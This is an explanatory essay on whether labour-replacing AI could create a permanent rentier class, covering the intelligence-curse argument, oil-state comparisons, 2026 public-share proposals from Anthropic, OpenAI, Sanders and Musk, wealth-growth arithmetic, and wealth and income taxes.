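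One person, Elon Musk, controls SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in February 2026. He owns roughly 45 percent of SpaceX but has about 82 percent of the votes, according to *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* (Lin, 2026). The company has 8.25 billion shares with one vote each and 5.33 billion with ten votes each.

The owners of chips and data centres increasingly own shares in AI companies. Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one, and five of them already sell it chips or computing capacity. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers to lend it money to pay for it, and now owns about a billion dollars of its stock. As an owner, Broadcom will share in any large rents Anthropic earns, and it can still collect what Anthropic owes it if competition wipes those rents out. Zinner adds that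 the suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, for instance when Anthropic misses a rent payment, though he has no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic.

Landowners and power companies are less likely to form a united ruling class. They got their rights through purchase, inheritance or government concessions, and they compete with one another. A developer who finds a site in Texas too expensive can look in Finland. The owners' power would grow only if good sites became scarce everywhere.

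### How does the intelligence curse work?

A government can live off AI without owning any of it, by taxing the companies that do. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that this would make governments neglect their citizens. They think governments and large companies look after people because people bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling.

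Today these reasons support a lot of public spending. A government that depends on taxing wages gains from schools, roads and honest courts, because they help people earn more. Companies also compete for skilled workers by offering benefits, which in Silicon Valley have included doing employees' laundry. People with money and education can then organise and demand more.

Labour-replacing AI would reverse the process. Companies would dismiss workers who cost more than machines, and governments would collect less tax from wages and more from the companies that make or use AI. Spending on education would no longer increase revenue, so governments would have no financial reason to pay for human teachers, even if parents preferred them. People without wages would also find it harder to make demands. A government that taxed AI heavily to support them might fall behind countries that didn't. Drago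 and Laine call this loss of incentives the intelligence curse.

Drago and Laine model the "intelligence curse" on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than comparable countries. A state that sells oil abroad needs wells, roads and ports, but it does not need most of its citizens to be productive. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil eventually runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need human workers, officials and soldiers. AI will not run out, and it could replace all of these people.

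Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take a rise in the corporate share towards levels like these as a sign of the curse. But the corporate share would also rise in a country that taxed AI companies to support its people, so it means little unless we also know how the government spends the money.

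### What do oil states show?

Drago and Laine's best comparison comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both extremely poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both had resource rents of just over $8,000 per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

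The two countries had similar rents, so rents cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog expect most oil autocracies to spend little on welfare, but find that those facing a credible threat of revolt spend more. The second of Drago and Laine's two reasons for looking after people therefore seems to matter more, since a ruler who doesn't need his subjects' taxes may still be afraid of them. Drago and Laine reply that he could return to repression once the danger passed, and that AI would help him detect a revolt before it began.

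Norway is the most encouraging case. It has invested its oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and it ranks second on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. But Norway had been a stable democracy with capable officials for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This finding should reassure people in today's democracies more than people in autocracies.

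Norway is a weaker counterexample than it looks, though, because its government gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil. It therefore still needs educated people who work and pay taxes. If machines did almost all the work, the government would no longer need these workers, and no oil state has yet shown how a democracy would behave in that situation.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo, another of Drago and Laine's examples, is weaker evidence. It has untapped minerals worth $24 trillion, yet nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But minerals still in the ground provide no revenue, and long wars have done much to keep the country poor.

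Trammell and Ho suspect that this kind of argument is too fatalistic, because almost every developed country supports elderly, disabled and destitute people whose work it does not need. This is a fair point, but pensioners vote, and most workers hope to become pensioners, so both have reason to defend pensions. It is less clear that the owners of machines would defend payments they never expected to need.

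### Is AI really like oil?

An oil field stays where it is, and the state usually decides who may drill there. Companies in several countries are racing to develop AI, and a government can't count on it in the same way. Competitors can imitate a new model within months, chips wear out or become obsolete, and companies can build their next data centre abroad. Competition also passes much of the benefit to customers. If useful models become cheap enough, people might run their own instead of depending on a few powerful owners.

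This objection weakens one part of the intelligence curse argument. Drago and Laine expect AI developers to become "the new rentiers", collecting payments from the whole economy, but falling prices and open-weight models make that less likely. The rest of the argument does not require a monopoly. Competition would make AI cheaper, so it would replace workers sooner. The profits would go to the businesses that use AI or to the owners of chips, land and energy, and a government could fund itself by taxing them. Someone who runs a free model at home would still need an income to pay for food and electricity.

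AI also differs from oil in that governments have had some warning, and they can decide who will share the income before most of it arrives. Few countries built strong institutions in anticipation of finding oil.

### Could AI systems be the owners?

An AI system could own property only if the law treated it as a person, as it already treats companies. US courts have so far refused to recognise an AI system even as an author or an inventor. But an AI system could control property without owning it. Suppose a pension fund let an AI system choose its investments and cast its shareholder votes, and the trustees approved every decision because the results were good. The members would keep the income, while the AI system decided what happened to their property.

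On a larger scale, this would resemble the future Beren describes, in which all of humanity lives off an economy run by AI systems. People might be equal to one another and very rich, but they would have roughly as little control as an Anthropic shareholder without a vote, and would depend on the systems continuing to act for their benefit.

### How could everyone own a share?

In June 2026, Trammell and Ho classified the main ways to share income after AGI by how much control over capital each would give citizens. The table lists them from least control to most.

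| Scheme | How it works | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Owners give money away because other owners expect it | Needs no legislation | Stops if the owners change their minds |
| Universal basic income | The state pays everyone cash | People decide how to spend it | Depends on the state's willingness and ability to keep taxing |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state owns capital and distributes the income | Can vote as one large shareholder and collect dividends from companies that move abroad | Officials stand between citizens and their capital |
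| Universal basic capital | Each citizen owns shares | Citizens receive dividends and vote without going through the state | People may sell, and small shareholders rarely act together |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Citizens can also shut down some of the machines | Citizens can withhold production, as strikers do | Someone could sabotage essential services |

This order is not strict. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a democratically run fund that used its votes forcefully might give citizens more control than millions of scattered shareholders would have. They also mention universal basic services, in which the government would provide necessities such as food and housing for free. That scheme restricts what people can receive and gives them no capital.

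They ask why a government should give people shares when anyone who wanted shares could buy them with a basic income, and they offer three possible reasons. People used to living on wages might save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership might protect everyone, including people who own nothing, from a few very powerful owners. One large fund might also invest more cheaply than millions of individuals and get access to private companies that small investors cannot invest in.

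Kill switches are meant to replace workers' current power to strike. If every citizen could stop an equal share of the machines, one person's switch would hardly matter, but a tenth of the population acting together could stop a tenth of production, which a government would find hard to ignore. But people protesting a new law could also cut off a hospital's electricity. Trammell and Ho offer the idea mainly to show how far direct control could go, and acknowledge that it would be immensely risky if done badly.

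In June they wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody proposed relying on philanthropy. By the end of October, Anthropic and Musk had each promised to give shares worth billions of dollars to the public.

### What did companies and politicians offer in 2026?

**Anthropic's fund.** On October 18, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5 percent of the company's shares if shareholders approved. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the announcement with the registration statement Anthropic filed eight days later. The filing reports that Anthropic has already contributed 846,840,960 shares of the class without a general vote. It does not mention a shareholder vote on the contribution.

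Anthropic's board may add up to 2 percent more each time the share price rises 50 percent above the previous milestone, starting from the offer price. At an offer price of 83 dollars, the first three milestones would be about 125, 187 and 280 dollars. A milestone counts only if the price closes above it on at least 90 of 120 trading days. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, and the board decides who gets the money until it approves a separate governance structure. Anthropic has suggested large donations to charities or direct payments to specific groups, but has not promised the public a dividend.

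**A government stake in OpenAI.** According to the American Action Forum, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 to give people a direct share of the gains from AI. In June, President Trump said that the American public might become "a partner" with AI companies, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to the government. In July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that each leading AI company give the government 5 percent of its equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). *A Share of the Rent* (Cellini, 2026) found no sign of progress by late October. There is no public agreement on whether the government could vote its shares or would have to pay the proceeds to citizens.

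**The Sanders bill.** Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. His office describes its terms in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent in their own stock. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business, in which the public would receive its stake. Seven commissioners would manage the fund and use its votes to block decisions that harm the public. The president would nominate them from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

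The tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above 200 million dollars, according to a June article in Fortune (2026). In a survey that month, about seven in ten Americans supported a 50 percent transfer. The bill was still a proposal when Cellini compared the offers in October. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

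**Musk's shares for children.** In October, Musk promised every child in the United States a share of SpaceX, and in November he raised the offer to two. SpaceX will give one newly issued share to every active Trump Account, a tax-advantaged investment account for children that Congress created in 2025, and Musk will match it from his own holdings (SpaceX, 2026). Lin reports that the company's shares are due in December 2026 and Musk's in June 2027, when he becomes free to transfer his stock. At $127.44 a share, the two shares would be worth about $255. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* that the price had fallen about 13 percent since Musk's first promise.

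Families generally can't sell donated shares until five years have passed or the account's childhood period ends, whichever comes first. SpaceX hasn't said whether accounts that no parent has claimed will qualify. Issuing new shares for the company's half of the gift spreads the cost of that half across all shareholders, so Musk bears a little under half of that cost. He has since promised another share every year but hasn't explained how that would work. If he gave 70 million shares a year from his own holdings, his present stake would last about 87 years.

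### What would these offers pay?

The annual payment per person is

payment = r × V / N,

where V is the value of the shares, r is the annual return and N is the number of people who share it. The table assumes a 5 percent return, the rate Sanders uses, and a US population of 340 million. It values Anthropic's fund at the 83-dollar offer price and OpenAI at its autumn valuation of 1.25 trillion dollars.

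| Stake | Value (billions) | People who share it | Payment per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $62.5 | All Americans | $9 |
| Anthropic's fund | $70 | All Americans | $10 |
| Two SpaceX shares per child | $18 | 70 million children | $13 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's bill | $700 | All Americans | $103 |
| Sanders's fund (50% of those companies) | $7,000 | All Americans | $1,029 |

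These figures are illustrations, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised such a payment. The figures also assume the returns arrive as cash. If a company paid no dividends, a fund would have to sell shares every year to get any money, and would gradually give up its votes.

Later gifts could make the smaller offers more generous. If Anthropic's shares passed 280 dollars and the board approved all three additions, the fund would own about 11 percent of the company and could pay each American roughly 75 dollars a year. If a newborn received two SpaceX shares now and another every year for 18 years, and the price rose 5 percent annually, the 20 shares would then be worth about 6,100 dollars and could provide about 300 dollars a year.

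None of these amounts would replace a wage. To pay every American 30,000 dollars a year at a 5 percent return, a fund would need about 204 trillion dollars, 29 times the estimated value of Sanders's fund. Norway's fund could pay about 15,000 dollars per person at the same rate, because Norway has only about 5.6 million people. AI companies might grow enough to close the gap, as Sanders hopes. Abundance could also make a smaller payment go further, but under rentism, cheap production would not guarantee low prices.

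Most people in the world would get nothing from Sanders's fund, a US government stake in OpenAI or Musk's gift. AI companies collect money from customers in many countries, but these proposals would share some of it only among Americans. A worker in India who lost her job to an American AI system would get none of this money, even though customers in India had paid some of it.

### Would a dividend end the hierarchy?

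Cellini thinks the offers of October 2026 leave the important part of ownership unchanged. He compares AI companies to landlords who offer their tenants a share of the rent, and argues that what matters is "what they will leave intact". Musk's gift, for example, would reduce his share of the votes by only about a tenth of a percentage point, even if all 70 million new shares could vote against him.

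Even a very large gift of shares may not transfer control. If SpaceX gave a public fund half the company by issuing 13.58 billion new shares with one vote each, the fund would have only 18 percent of the votes, and Musk would still have about 67 percent. Sanders's bill is meant to prevent this by giving the government voting rights and seats on the board. Anthropic's fund, by contrast, holds 5 percent of the shares but has no general vote and belongs to the company itself.

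Income alone could still do a lot of good. In an automated economy of 100 people, one owner might receive the entire annual income of 100 million dollars. If a public fund took over 5 percent of the capital and divided the income from that share equally, everyone would receive 50,000 dollars a year. Nobody would be poor, but the owner would have about 1,900 times as much income as anyone else. With half the capital in the fund, everyone would receive 500,000 dollars and the owner would have 101 times as much as anyone else. Incomes would be roughly equal only if the fund owned nearly everything.

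Control also matters because it determines what people pay. Suppose every household pays 10,000 dollars a year to use a replicator that costs nothing to run. A public fund owns half the company and gives each household 5,000 dollars back, so each household's net cost is 5,000 dollars. If the fund could use its votes to cut the fee to 1,000 dollars, the dividend would fall to 500 dollars, but every household would be 4,500 dollars better off. A fund that tried only to maximise its dividend would keep the fee high.

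If the fee is F and the public owns a fraction s of the company, each household pays a net (1 − s)F. The public can lower this cost by owning more of the company or by reducing the fee. A government could cap fees or shorten patents without owning any shares, but Trammell and Ho point out that ownership still works when a company moves beyond the reach of a country's laws.

Paying people a dividend without giving them control over AI and natural resources would soften the hierarchy, but it might also help rentism last. Frase considered a guaranteed income as one way for owners to keep their customers, and people who can afford the licence fees have less reason to revolt. Unless the dividend is very large, it does not change who sets the fees or who can refuse access.

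Public control would create a hierarchy of its own. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* describes the power that Sanders's commissioners would have over the AI industry and the wider economy. Voters could influence these appointments through elections, whereas they have no such influence over Anthropic's founders. But the government would become an owner of the companies it regulates. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. That would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow, so officials might hesitate to delay a dangerous model or to make the company charge less.

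A large public fund could also cause the intelligence curse, by giving a government an income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work. Much would depend on who receives the money first. Norway uses its fund to pay for public services, while Alaska pays dividends from its fund directly to residents. If citizens received most of the income from AI and the government had to tax them to fund its work, it would again have a financial reason to care how well off they were. That would restore some of the government's dependence on citizens, which Drago and Laine fear losing, as long as the government didn't interfere with the payments.

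## How could a rentier class form and become permanent?

People can still become owners of capital by working. A surgeon who invests part of a high salary may, after thirty years, receive as much from her shares as from the hospital. A rentier class would become permanent only if this route closed and existing fortunes stayed intact. AI that replaces labour would close the route almost by definition. Its effect on existing fortunes is less obvious, because bad investments, new industries, large families and extravagant heirs have all broken up fortunes in the past.

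### The salaried rich

In 1941 the political theorist James Burnham predicted that managers would displace capitalists in running the economy. According to *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026), an essay in the magazine *Noema*, the managers did rise, but by becoming capitalists themselves. The economist Branko Milanović calls the result homoploutia, from the Greek for "same" and "wealth". It means that the same people are in the top tenth of the population for income from work, income from capital and total income. About 3 percent of Americans are in this group. In Mexico the figure is below 1 percent, because the rich there seldom work for a wage, and well-paid doctors and lawyers seldom own enough property.

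The American share has grown since the early 1980s, while inequality rose and mobility between generations fell. The timing does not prove causation, but parents with both kinds of income can give their children both an expensive education and an inheritance. AI that replaces labour would make the education worth much less and leave the inheritance intact. The summary of the essay's Italian edition, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), announces the end of a forty-year period in which the same people held the best jobs and received much of the financial income.

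Milanović was less sure of this when he wrote alone. *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence* describes a society of four classes. A "surplus population" at the bottom lives on state payments. Service workers whose jobs AI can't yet do rank above it, then the homoploutic class, and then perhaps thousands of extraordinarily rich people at the top. He thinks the homoploutic class might grow, because its members can use their salaries to buy shares in the most profitable companies.

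The two predictions are compatible if they apply to different periods. While AI is still replacing workers, a high salary is a good way to acquire capital. Once the salaries stop, people who have bought enough shares become rentiers and the others fall out of the class. This change may have begun, since Krugman sees concentrated ownership replacing education as a source of American inequality in *The New Inequality* (2026).

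### When money can buy talent

Rudolf Laine, who wrote *The Intelligence Curse* with Luke Drago, argued in an earlier essay that AI would make existing wealth more powerful because wealthy people could buy ability directly. This is surprisingly hard today. For example, Samuel Langley had generous funding to build an aeroplane, but he lost to the Wright brothers, who paid for their work with income from their bicycle shop.

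A rich person who knows little physics can't easily tell which physicist to hire. The best are rare and expensive, and many would refuse to leave a problem they love to work on a stranger's. Investors therefore give large sums to the founders of new companies and let them keep many of the shares, which is how many people without money become very rich.

An AI system as good as the best physicist would be much easier to hire than the physicist. Its developer could run thousands of copies, so every customer could use the best system. Competition would push its price towards the cost of the computing it uses, and it would work on almost any problem a customer chose. A venture capital fund could then start hundreds of companies run by AI and keep the shares that now go to founders.

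Laine expects scientists and public intellectuals to lose their chance of outstanding success too. Politics might change least, because voters probably want human representatives. Even his best case, a richer and more unequal Norway, has almost no social mobility. Important people there would owe their positions to something that happened before AGI, such as an uncle's job at OpenAI.

Rich companies with talented staff do not always win today. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had far more money than OpenAI, but OpenAI released ChatGPT first. If large companies lose because they are slow to change direction, better workers may not solve the problem. Cheap AI would also help founders without money, because they could hire the same AIs as everyone else to do their research.

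However, a founder who hires the same researchers as everyone else has no advantage. A richer rival could copy her idea within days and test a thousand variations. Laine's argument therefore requires only that people without capital have nothing scarce to sell, and it holds even if today's big companies could be beaten. Athletes and singers would be exceptions if audiences still wanted human performers, but audiences tend to concentrate on a few stars.

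### Frozen ranks

Investors would also keep their places in the wealth ranking if everyone's money grew at the same rate, as in the scenario Scott Alexander describes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He expects equal returns because everyone could consult equally good AI advisers. Before returns evened out, shares in AI companies might rise enormously and create a new group of trillionaires.

Suppose everyone earns a return r each year and spends a fraction s of their wealth. Someone who starts with W₀ has, after t years,

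W = W₀(1 + r − s)^t.

Everyone's wealth grows by the same factor, so the ratio between any two fortunes never changes. If the return is 10 percent a year and everyone spends 4 percent of their wealth, a person who starts with 100,000 dollars will have 1.84 million after 50 years. Someone who starts with 10 million will have 184 million, which is still a hundred times as much.

In reality, poorer people have to spend a larger fraction of what they own. Suppose the person with $100,000 needs $15,000 a year to live on, while the one with $10 million spends $150,000. Neither has a job, both earn 10 percent a year on their wealth, and both pay their expenses at the end of each year.

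| Years | Poorer person | Richer person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $10 million | 100 |
| 5 | $69,000 | $15.2 million | 219 |
| 10 | $20,000 | $23.5 million | 1,159 |
| 11.5 | $0 | $27 million | n/a |

The richer person spends ten times as much, but that is only 1.5 percent of his fortune, against 15 percent of hers. If c is the amount someone spends each year, the wealth left after t years is

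W = c/r + (W₀ − c/r)(1 + r)^t.

The threshold is c/r, the fortune whose income exactly covers the spending. For the poorer person it is 150,000 dollars. With a dollar more she would grow richer forever, and with a dollar less she would eventually run out. Today people can cross this threshold by earning a wage. Without wages, it would divide a population into rentiers and dependants, even if nobody cheated and everyone earned the same return.

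A basic income could stop the poorer person's decline. If both people received 15,000 dollars a year and spent the same as before, after eleven and a half years she would have 300,000 dollars and he would have 27.3 million. His wealth would fall from 100 times hers to 91 times. The payment would keep her out of poverty but barely change her rank, at least if someone else paid the tax that funded it.

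Milanović (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, mentions another protection, a form of universal basic capital in which citizens may not sell their shares in leading AI companies. In the example, this ban would preserve the poorer person's capital but leave her with 10,000 dollars a year, less than she needs.

Basic income could also create a hierarchy of age. Alexander imagines payments of 50,000 dollars a year and an early period in which investments grow a thousandfold each year. Someone who invested half of one year's payment would have 25 million dollars a year later, while a neighbour who spent everything would have only the next payment. If people also stopped dying of old age, everyone alive at the start could remain far richer than everyone born later. Even if investments grew only 10 percent a year, 1,000 dollars invested a century before someone's birth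 would be worth almost 14 million dollars by then.

### From frozen ranks to a widening gap

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing until a war or a wasteful heir interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

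They think the past had a built-in correction for inequality. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated equipment, the return on it fell and wages rose. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that machines do not easily substitute for labour, which supports this view, at least for the United States. If robots can use the hammers, the correction disappears, because owners can keep adding both without running short of hands.

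Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest the income Gini might settle around 0.95 after full automation if everyone had the same tax rate, saving rate and rate of return, and nobody suffered a sudden loss. The highest income Gini any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

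Income would become even more unequal than wealth is now because rich and poor people own different kinds of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mainly their homes, which contribute nothing to automated production. Company shares would gain much more, and the richest tenth of American households own 93 percent of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1 percent.

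The gap would then widen if the rich went on saving more or earning higher returns, even by a small margin. If one investor earns 11 percent a year and another earns 10, and neither spends anything, the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's grows by 57 percent in 50 years.

Small investors already miss some of the best returns because they can't buy into private companies. These companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to about 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep rising, because the value of a young company increasingly lies in secret technology that outsiders can't assess. If a few people owned nearly everything, companies would also have little reason to sell shares to the public.

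Their example of a closed company was Musk's xAI. A year later, ordinary investors could buy shares in Anthropic and in SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. Even the largest AI companies still needed money from public investors in 2026, so the trend towards private ownership is not inevitable. But both companies were already very valuable when the public could first buy shares, and the earlier gains went to earlier investors.

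Poor countries could also lose their means of catching up with rich ones. They have been able to grow faster than rich countries by importing machinery to make their workers more productive. If machines can run without workers, a country with little capital has much less to offer. Trammell and Patel expect incomes per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country starts with. For citizens of a poor country, both their own rank and their country's might then stop changing.

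### Will capital really take everything?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that labour's share of income could fall a long way if machines became better substitutes for people, but he doubts that it would fall to zero. That would happen only if people had no comparative advantage over machines in anything, or if capital kept growing without limit while labour did not.

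Capital keeps growing only as long as new machines earn enough to justify buying them. Albrecht assumes that savers want a return of 3 to 5 percent a year after subtracting the machines' loss of value. An investor who wants 4 percent therefore needs a building that loses 5 percent of its value each year to earn 9 percent, and AI chips that lose 30 percent to earn 34 percent. Rapid progress makes machines better at replacing workers, but it also makes existing machines obsolete sooner, so investment might stop while workers still receive, say, 30 percent of income.

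That would make a large difference to social mobility, because some workers could save enough to become owners if workers still earned nearly a third of all income. But Albrecht's argument is about how far automation will go, so it is much less reassuring if labour-replacing AI arrives, as rentism assumes.

Albrecht's warning that taxes can lower wages is harder to dismiss. A tax that discourages investment has this effect while workers still need machines to be productive. Trammell and Patel recommend heavy taxes on capital for a fully automated economy. A government that adopted them too early could hurt the people it meant to help, but if it waited, the owners of capital might become too powerful to tax.

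The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises by "basic math", but he finds the premises absurd. One is that humans would remain the main owners of capital in a world run by much more capable AI. Another is that everyone would go on respecting property rights, even over whole galaxies. His objection is about whether anyone would keep a fortune at all, and it doesn't change how fortunes would compare while property rights hold.

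Mowshowitz also asks why inequality would matter if everyone were rich. He would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. But he takes seriously the objection that great wealth turns into political power.

### What breaks up fortunes?

**New industries.** Much of each year's growth comes from small companies that expand quickly by taking customers from established ones. Their founders often become richer than the heirs to older fortunes. Trammell and Patel think this source of turnover among the rich would disappear once the entrepreneurs were AI systems that existing owners could buy and bequeath.

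New industries could still ruin some of the rich. Milanović points out that AI may make a lot of existing capital useless and impoverish the people who own the "wrong" kind. A family whose money was all in office buildings might lose it to one that owned robot factories. Wealth would then move between owners without reaching anyone who had none. A family could protect itself from such losses by owning a little of everything, as long as it could buy into the new companies early.

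**Division among heirs.** If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild inherits a sixteenth of the fortune. Alexander notes that dividing large fortunes shrinks them less when returns are high. At 3 percent a year, a fortune grows to about 2.4 times its size in 30 years, so each of four children inherits less than the parent had. At 10 percent, it grows to 17 times its size, and each child inherits more than four times what the parent had.

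Dividing fortunes among heirs narrows the gap between rich and poor families only if the rich have more children than other people. If a rich family has a hundred times as much as a poor one, and each divides its wealth among four children, each rich child still has a hundred times as much as each poor one. Alexander speculates that artificial wombs and robot nannies might allow some rich people to have thousands of children, but others would not want to, and their fortunes would stay whole. If medicine greatly extended life, owners might not leave anything to divide.

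**Overspending.** Heirs can still waste a fortune, though high returns make this harder. At a 10 percent return, someone with $10 million has to spend more than $1 million a year before their wealth falls. Trammell and Patel expect overspending to become the main limit on how long family fortunes last. They also expect families to guard against it with trusts that pay heirs an income but stop them from spending the capital. A family that lost everything could rarely recover, because its members would have no wages to save.

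Overspending would therefore remove people from the rentier class without letting many others in. The poorer person in the example above loses her capital in the same way, even though she lives modestly.

**Luck.** Equal advice does not produce equal results if people take different risks. If a bet doubles the stake 60 percent of the time and loses it otherwise, someone who always bets everything has less than a 1 percent chance of having any money left after ten rounds, while someone who never bets gains nothing. Wealth grows fastest in the long run, by about 2 percent a round, if a person always stakes a fifth of it.

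This is an example of the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to risk to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth. Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, those who roughly follow the rule will eventually own almost everything. Luck would still ruin reckless investors and occasionally make a poor gambler rich, but over a long enough time it would also concentrate wealth among patient families who followed the rule.

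**Gifts.** Alexander isn't worried about a permanent underclass. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* describes capture by oligarchs as a "tiny shoreline" between the annihilation of humanity and abundance for everyone. Even if oligarchs did take control, he expects their generosity to be enough for everyone else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, so Alexander suggests that the worst outcome for the rest of us might be owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

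Alexander's joke depends on fortunes becoming astronomically large. A tenth of a trillion-dollar fortune, shared among 8 billion people, would give each person $12.50. A tenth of a fortune a million times larger would make everyone a multimillionaire, but the donor would keep the other nine-tenths and remain far richer than any of them. Gifts could end poverty in a rich enough world, and they would continue after automation as long as owners felt generous, but they would rarely change who was richest.

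Charitable foundations might even become powerful owners. American law generally requires them to spend 5 percent of their assets a year. A foundation that earned 10 percent could meet this requirement and still grow by about 5 percent a year. Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5 percent, in which case the requirement would barely slow foundations' growth.

**Space.** Alexander suggests, more speculatively, that settling other planets would give ordinary people bargaining power. The galaxy has some 400 billion stars and the world has about 3,000 billionaires, so an owner who wanted subjects for his own planet might have to attract them with better living conditions. That would help only if the owners wanted human company and could not raise settlers of their own.

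### Could taxes do it?

Taxation is the only force on this list that a society can strengthen on purpose. Piketty compared r, the return on capital, with g, the growth rate of the economy. Alexander thinks voters would quite likely tax the rich until r, after tax, fell below g. If the economy grew 10 percent a year and a large fortune grew only 8 percent after tax, its share of all wealth would halve about every 38 years. That decline would make people more equal only if the money went to those who had less.

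Full automation would remove one argument against such taxes, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. But it would also make capital easier to move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she sends all her new investment to the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a return of 5 percent, she would have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other after about a decade. At a return of 100 percent, it would take less than a year. They conclude that governments would have to coordinate their taxes, but they are not confident that this would happen.

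They especially favour taxing large inheritances. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so a tax on it should deter less saving than a tax on the living. Mowshowitz replies that owners in such a world might never die, which would leave no inheritances to tax.

Leonard Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, compares several taxes in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. His basic model has 2,000 simulated people and runs for 600 periods, while the share of tasks done by machines rises from 50 to about 95 percent. People earn different returns on their wealth, and those who earn high returns in one period tend to earn them in the next. About 2 percent of the population die each period, and newcomers with little wealth replace them. Wossnig ran each experiment at least ten times with different random numbers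 and averaged the results.

| Policy | Gini coefficient for household wealth |
|---|---|
| No taxes | 0.63 |
| Income tax and basic income | 0.58 |
| Progressive wealth tax | 0.17 |
| Wealth tax | 0.15 |

Wealth taxes reduced inequality sharply in the model, while a 30 percent income tax combined with a basic income hardly changed it. Most of the effect came from the first percentage point of the wealth tax. A 1 percent tax lowered the Gini coefficient to 0.19 and a 2 percent tax lowered it to 0.15, but higher rates did not lower it further. People in the model can hide wealth or move it abroad, and at a 5 percent tax rate they held 7.6 percent of it offshore.

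One likely reason for the difference is that companies in the model reinvest much of their profit. This makes their shares more valuable but gives the owners no income for the government to tax. A wealth tax applies to those gains every year. An income tax that also counted rising share values might do much better than the one in the simulation.

The effect of a wealth tax also depends on the rate of return. A 2 percent wealth tax takes two-fifths of the income from capital that earns 5 percent, but only a fiftieth if the capital earns 100 percent. Trammell and Patel expect very high returns in an automated economy, at least for a time, and a 1 percent wealth tax would then barely slow the growth of a fortune. An income tax would automatically collect more as returns rose.

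The simulation also makes redistribution easier than it would be in practice. The state collects part of the wealth tax in shares, at the value recorded in the companies' accounts, and nobody has to sell anything in a falling market. In the well-funded versions, including the one with the income tax, the state gradually becomes the majority owner of the economy. Wossnig therefore treats the size of the effect as an upper limit.

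Two other assumptions make the model a poor guide to a permanent rentier class. First, workers and machines still complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, so people keep earning wages and buying shares with them. Second, the 2 percent of people who die each period are replaced by newcomers who start with little, so large fortunes do not pass intact from parent to child. The population turns over this way about a dozen times during a run. Labour-replacing AI would weaken the first of these limits on inequality, and family trusts would weaken the second. Keeping both may be why the model's untaxed economy is no more unequal than the United States today. The results are better evidence about which taxes work during automation than about what would happen after it.

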